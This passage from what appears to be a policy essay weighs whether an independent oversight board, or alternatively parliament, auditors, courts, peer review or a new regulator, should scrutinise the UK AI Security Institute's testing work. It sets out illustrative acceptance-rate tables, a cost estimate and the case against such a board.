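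The GAO's fake trial suggests a sixth method. Once a year, with the chair's agreement, an outside reviewer could put a serious mistake into one of the board's papers, such as a success rate that doesn't match the results in the appendix. If no members noticed, they were probably not reading the appendices. The reviewer would have to correct the mistake before anyone acted on it. Doing this more than once a year would make members suspect the staff of making every real error on purpose.

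### Two boards with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two boards each make 20 recommendations in a year, and the safety body each one oversees accepts 18 of them, or 90%. Staff at both bodies wrote down their plans in the sealed notes proposed earlier, before hearing the advice. A third board is more demanding, and the body it oversees accepts only half of its recommendations.

| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
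|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accepted | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Accepted, but already planned | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Altered a decision | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Alteration still in place two years later | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Lasting alterations as a share of recommendations | 55% | 5% | 40% |

Two oversight boards could publish the same sentence about their success after making different kinds of recommendations. One might have recommended repeating a doubtful test with more attempts, or publishing a result that a developer wanted to hide. The other might have recommended that the body "continue to strengthen" its procedures and hire a biologist for a post it had already advertised.

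Board B's members may have been diligent and honest. They may have asked staff which recommendations would be practical, and staff naturally suggested things from their own work plan. Each acceptance would then have encouraged the board to make more recommendations of the same kind. Board C changed nine times as many decisions as Board B, although its acceptance rate makes it look like a failure.

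Even the bottom row needs careful reading, because Board A's 55% is based on only 20 recommendations and has a 95% confidence range of about 32% to 77%. A fall to 40% the next year might be due to chance. The recommendations also differ in importance. If Board B's single alteration stopped a test that would have harmed people, Board B may have done more good that year than Board A.

### Outside review, expiry dates and the board's own staff

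Someone outside both the board and the safety body should read the files about every three years. The reviewer could choose ten decisions at random, add the two or three most contentious, and trace what changed between the first draft and the final version of each. The reviewer should also interview people who have left, because they have less to lose by being frank.

Reviews held on a fixed timetable can miss a crisis. The letter from 93 staff at the Turing Institute came roughly halfway between the 2023 and 2026 reviews. The rules could let a fifth of the safety body's staff, or any three board members, ask for an early review.

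A sunset clause closes the board on a set date unless someone renews it. Under American law, most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them. The deadline forces someone to ask whether the board is still useful. But officials can renew a useless committee by updating its paperwork, and a government can let a troublesome one expire.

A safer version would require a published outside review and a vote in the legislature every six years, and the board would continue until the vote. If the reviewer found no sign that the board had changed any decisions or that staff had improved their plans because they expected its questions, the legislature should close or redesign the board. A board that does nothing can be worse than no board, because ministers and the public may believe that somebody is checking.

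The simplest remedy for the 200-page bundle is to give the board a few staff who work only for it. If 12 members each read all 200 pages, the reading takes 80 hours in total. An analyst could read the bundle in a couple of days, check the appendices and write six pages on what the members need to decide. The same person could track old recommendations, which part-time members tend to forget. The board would also need at least a week to use the analyst's work, so the chair should be able to postpone any decision whose papers arrived late, except in an emergency.

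One risk of reserved staff is that members come to rely on the six pages as they once relied on the safety body's summary. To guard against this, each member could read one complete file per meeting, chosen in rotation, and compare it with the analyst's account. The board should also hire and assess these staff itself, because an analyst on loan from the safety body who expects to return in a year has a reason to avoid embarrassing a future manager.

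## Would a parliament, an auditor or a regulator do the job better?

A government might reasonably prefer to use its existing institutions instead of setting up a board. Whether those institutions would be enough depends on what someone wants to know about the safety body.

| Overseer | Was the money well spent? | Was the test valid? | Was the decision lawful? | Did the body study the right risk? | Main weakness |
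|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select committee | Partly | Seldom | Partly | Yes | Little time and few technical staff |
| Audit office | Yes | Seldom | For spending | No | Small bodies rarely get its attention |
| Court | No | Seldom | Yes | No | Somebody has to sue |
| Information law | Documents only | Documents only | Documents only | Documents only | People must know what to ask for |
| Peer review | No | Yes | No | Partly | Reviewers see only what authors submit |
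| Regulator of AI companies | No | When it relies on the test | No | Partly | Its job is to oversee companies |
| Oversight board | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | It needs scarce experts and takes up staff time |

### What MPs can do

Select committees are good at making people answer each other in public. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns. The MPs put this evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). (The committee, formerly the Business and Trade Committee, had struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI that summer.) MPs also have a better claim than any board to say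 which risks matter most, because voters elected them.

The parliamentary committee's 11 members are much worse placed to judge a test. Their report on AI safety was their eleventh of the session. The committee can appoint specialist advisers, but an adviser without security clearance could not read AISI's classified results.

MPs also find it hard to get details. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked which models AISI had tested, what it had found and what changes it had requested, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. In January 2026 a minister still declined to say which companies had given AISI early access.

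### Auditors have looked elsewhere

Neither the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) nor its American counterpart, the GAO, appears to have published a study of AISI or the US centre. Their work on AI has mostly covered the government's own use of the technology. *The NAO’s AI Strategy* (2026) concentrates on AI in public services, and the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines how federal agencies buy AI.

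AISI's small size probably explains much of this. Its former department spent £14.2 billion in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), and AISI's £66 million a year is less than 0.5% of that.

The National Audit Office (NAO) could still be useful. When it audited UKRI, the national research funder, it found adequate controls on the individual grants it examined, but UKRI could not combine its checks into a reliable overall picture. Someone should check whether AISI has the same problem with its £27 million of alignment grants. The NAO's *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags* also reported a delay in buying a supercomputer. The delay matters to AISI, which says it has priority access to publicly funded computing.

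But an auditor who can confirm that AISI got its computers at a good price may not know whether ten attempts were enough to test Mythos Preview. The National Audit Act 1983 also bars the NAO from questioning the merits of the government's policy objectives, so it could not have said whether ministers were right to drop bias from AISI's remit.

Auditors cannot make anyone act, either. In September 2025 the GAO reported that agencies had carried out only 4 of the 35 AI recommendations it made in December 2023. The White House science office declined to meet the GAO for that review, though it commented in writing. Under the plan of October 2026, the US centre's senior staff were due to report to two officials, one of whom is the head of the science office.

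### Courts, information requests and peer review

A British court could decide whether a minister had the power to narrow AISI's remit, or whether officials had considered the effect on equality as the law requires, but it would not normally decide whether the choice was wise. Someone also has to bring the case, usually within three months, and most people affected by a bad test will never hear about it.

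Freedom of information law helps people who already know roughly what they are looking for. Before July 2026, few outsiders would have thought to ask AISI for its risk assessment of open internet access in cyber tests. The law also covers only information that an organisation holds, so if staff never wrote down why they abandoned a test, AISI has nothing to release.

Scientific reviewers are the best judges of whether a test was valid. But journals often take months to review a paper, whereas AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within days. Reviewers also read only what authors submit, so they would never see an evaluation that AISI had decided not to publish.

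AISI can arrange quicker outside reviews itself, as it set out to do after the July incident, but it then chooses its own reviewer.

### What the Commons committee wants

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, proposes the most developed alternative. It calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

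Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block a release and suspend a service. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

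This division is sensible because developers might tell AISI less if it could also punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* likewise argues that AISI should be independent and technical but not a regulator. Somebody still needs enforcement powers, as the American experience shows. The US centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them.

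Other parliamentarians disagree about whether to have a single AI regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for one that would set and enforce policy, which might take some decisions about risk away from ministers. In a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a member of the last Conservative government praised AISI but opposed a single regulator, preferring to leave AI regulation to existing regulators.

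The government does not appear to have formally answered the committee as of early December. By convention it has two months, so a reply would be due in mid-January 2027. Ministers' earlier statements suggest some reluctance. In April 2026 Narayan said the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, though that leaves room to treat the most advanced models differently.

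On 30 November Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk, and 10 Downing Street announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He did not commit to a new regulator in that announcement.

A favourable reply from the government would not guarantee action. In its response to the science committee's 2024 report, the government accepted that AI needed its own legislation and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but AISI still has no law of its own.

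### Who would check AISI's evidence?

None of the ten gaps the committee identified concerns the quality of AISI's own work. The third, a lack of independent verification of safety claims, refers to developers' claims. But AISI's mistakes would matter more under the committee's plan than they do now, because a regulator could block a product because of them. AISI would also be helping to write the standards it tests against.

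The plan would produce some scrutiny without a board. A developer that lost a product launch would probably go to court and hire experts to attack the test, so AISI would have to defend its methods in detail. That would be a much tougher examination than any it faces today, but it would cover only cases where a test wrongly stopped a launch.

Suppose AISI tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It flags 8 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 of the 90 safe ones. Developers have a reason to challenge all 13 unfavourable results, but nobody has a reason to challenge the 87 favourable ones, including the two for dangerous models.

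The regulator could look for those two by paying another laboratory to repeat some tests. But if it had let the models go on sale because of AISI's results, finding a mistake would embarrass the regulator too. The regulator would also probably recruit from the same small group of specialists as AISI. An oversight board would have no release decisions to defend, so it would be freer to retest a random sample of reassuring results.

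Ministers already accept the principle of outside assessment. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. By the same reasoning, it would be odd to let AISI alone judge the quality of its own tests.

### The case against a board

AISI has done well without an oversight board. It found weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI then fixed, and it disclosed its own accident in July 2026. The most serious problem MPs found was that nobody can compel developers to do anything. A board would impose new duties on AISI, which has no power over anyone, and none on the companies. An MP with time to pass only one reform should probably choose a legal right of access to models.

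A board could also damage the qualities that make the AI Security Institute (AISI) useful. AISI says it was designed "like a startup in the government", to combine official authority with the speed of a private company. People who could earn far more at a developer may accept a government salary, but not if they also have to deal with constant committee papers. A board could do similar harm to ARIA, whose founding Act lets it favour research with a high risk of failure. If the board treated each failed project as a scandal, it would push ARIA towards low-risk projects that other funders already support.

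Specialists are also scarce. The Commons committee warns that the UK cannot manage AI safety unless the government can assemble the right skills. A board would compete with AISI for the same people, because a biologist who spends 25 days a year checking tests can't use that time to design them.

The board might also always be out of date. At AISI's rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. If the board met every three months, newer models could already be completing tasks almost 70% longer than those in the results it was discussing.

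Giving board members access to confidential files also increases the risk of leaks. If each person with access to a file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, adding three board members to ten staff raises the total risk from about 1% to 1.3%, an increase of almost a third. One leak could persuade a developer to stop sharing unreleased models, and AISI might then lose more ability to protect the public than any board could restore.

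These objections are strong, but they apply mainly to a board that approves tests in advance, reads everything and comments on each model. A board can avoid most of the delay by judging AISI's work afterwards and concentrating on methods, which change more slowly than models. AISI's assumption about internet access outlasted several generations of models, and a board that questioned it even six months late could have prevented the July incident.

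The leak problem has no complete solution. Members could read sensitive files only in AISI's offices, without taking copies. But developers would still have to trust a few more people, and some might refuse to.

The shortage of specialists is harder to solve. The board could recruit retired researchers, medical statisticians and academics who would never join AISI full-time, but it would still need at least two people who understand current models. If it cannot find them without weakening AISI's testing teams, the government should wait.

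### What a board would cost

This budget is a rough guess for a board of 12 with a small staff of its own.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 12 members, each paid £500 a day for 25 days | £150,000 |
| Five staff, including overheads | £500,000 |
| Repeating tests at other laboratories | £400,000 |
| Secure office and vetting | £150,000 |
| Legal advice and outside reviews | £100,000 |
| Total | £1.3 million |

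The total is about 2% of AISI's £66 million. A board with its own endowment would have to buy some services that the government could otherwise share with it, so it might cost closer to the £2 million suggested earlier, or 3%.

AISI's budget is also about to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. If that money is spread over four years, the £1.3 million board would cost about 1.4% of the new total.

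The same board would take a much larger share of a smaller body's budget. ARIA spent £31 million in 2024-25, and the board would have cost about 4% of that. The US centre receives about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The board would take about 16% of the centre's budget. The NAO has found that some of the government's accountability requirements suit small organisations poorly. Small safety bodies could share a board, or start with one independent reviewer and a budget for repeating tests.

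For AISI, the time taken from senior staff would matter more than the money. The reports suggested earlier would take about 125 working days a year. Finding files and answering the board's questions might take another 100, and replying to 20 recommendations at five days each would add 100 more, for a total of 325. That is only 1.5% of the time of 100 technical staff, but if half of it fell on the ten most senior people, each would lose about 16 days a year.

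Delay could be an even bigger problem. AISI aims to give early results within two weeks, so a board that took a week to approve each test would use up half that time.

### When a board is worth having

A board would waste time checking AISI's accounts, which auditors can do better, or repeating a published test that several universities had already repeated. It also should not give legal rulings or take over Parliament's role of deciding how much risk the country ought to accept.

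An oversight board would add most where the evidence is technical and unpublished. An MP may be entitled to ask about a withheld result but lack the training to judge it, and a university scientist who could judge it may have no right to see it. Board members would have both the training and the access. They could also follow a disputed decision from the first draft of a test to the advice ministers received, which no court or journal reviewer would normally do.

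The board would still need the other institutions. If the board found that AISI had wrongly reassured the public about a model, a select committee could question the minister within days, and a regulator could take the model off the market. The NAO could audit the board's spending.

The board could be smaller if the Commons committee's regulator had its own testers and routinely repeated AISI's tests, whether the results were reassuring or alarming. The board could then drop most of its £400,000 testing budget and concentrate on the results that AISI withholds. If there is no regulator, or if it simply accepts AISI's findings, the board should spend that money first on repeating tests that found nothing wrong.
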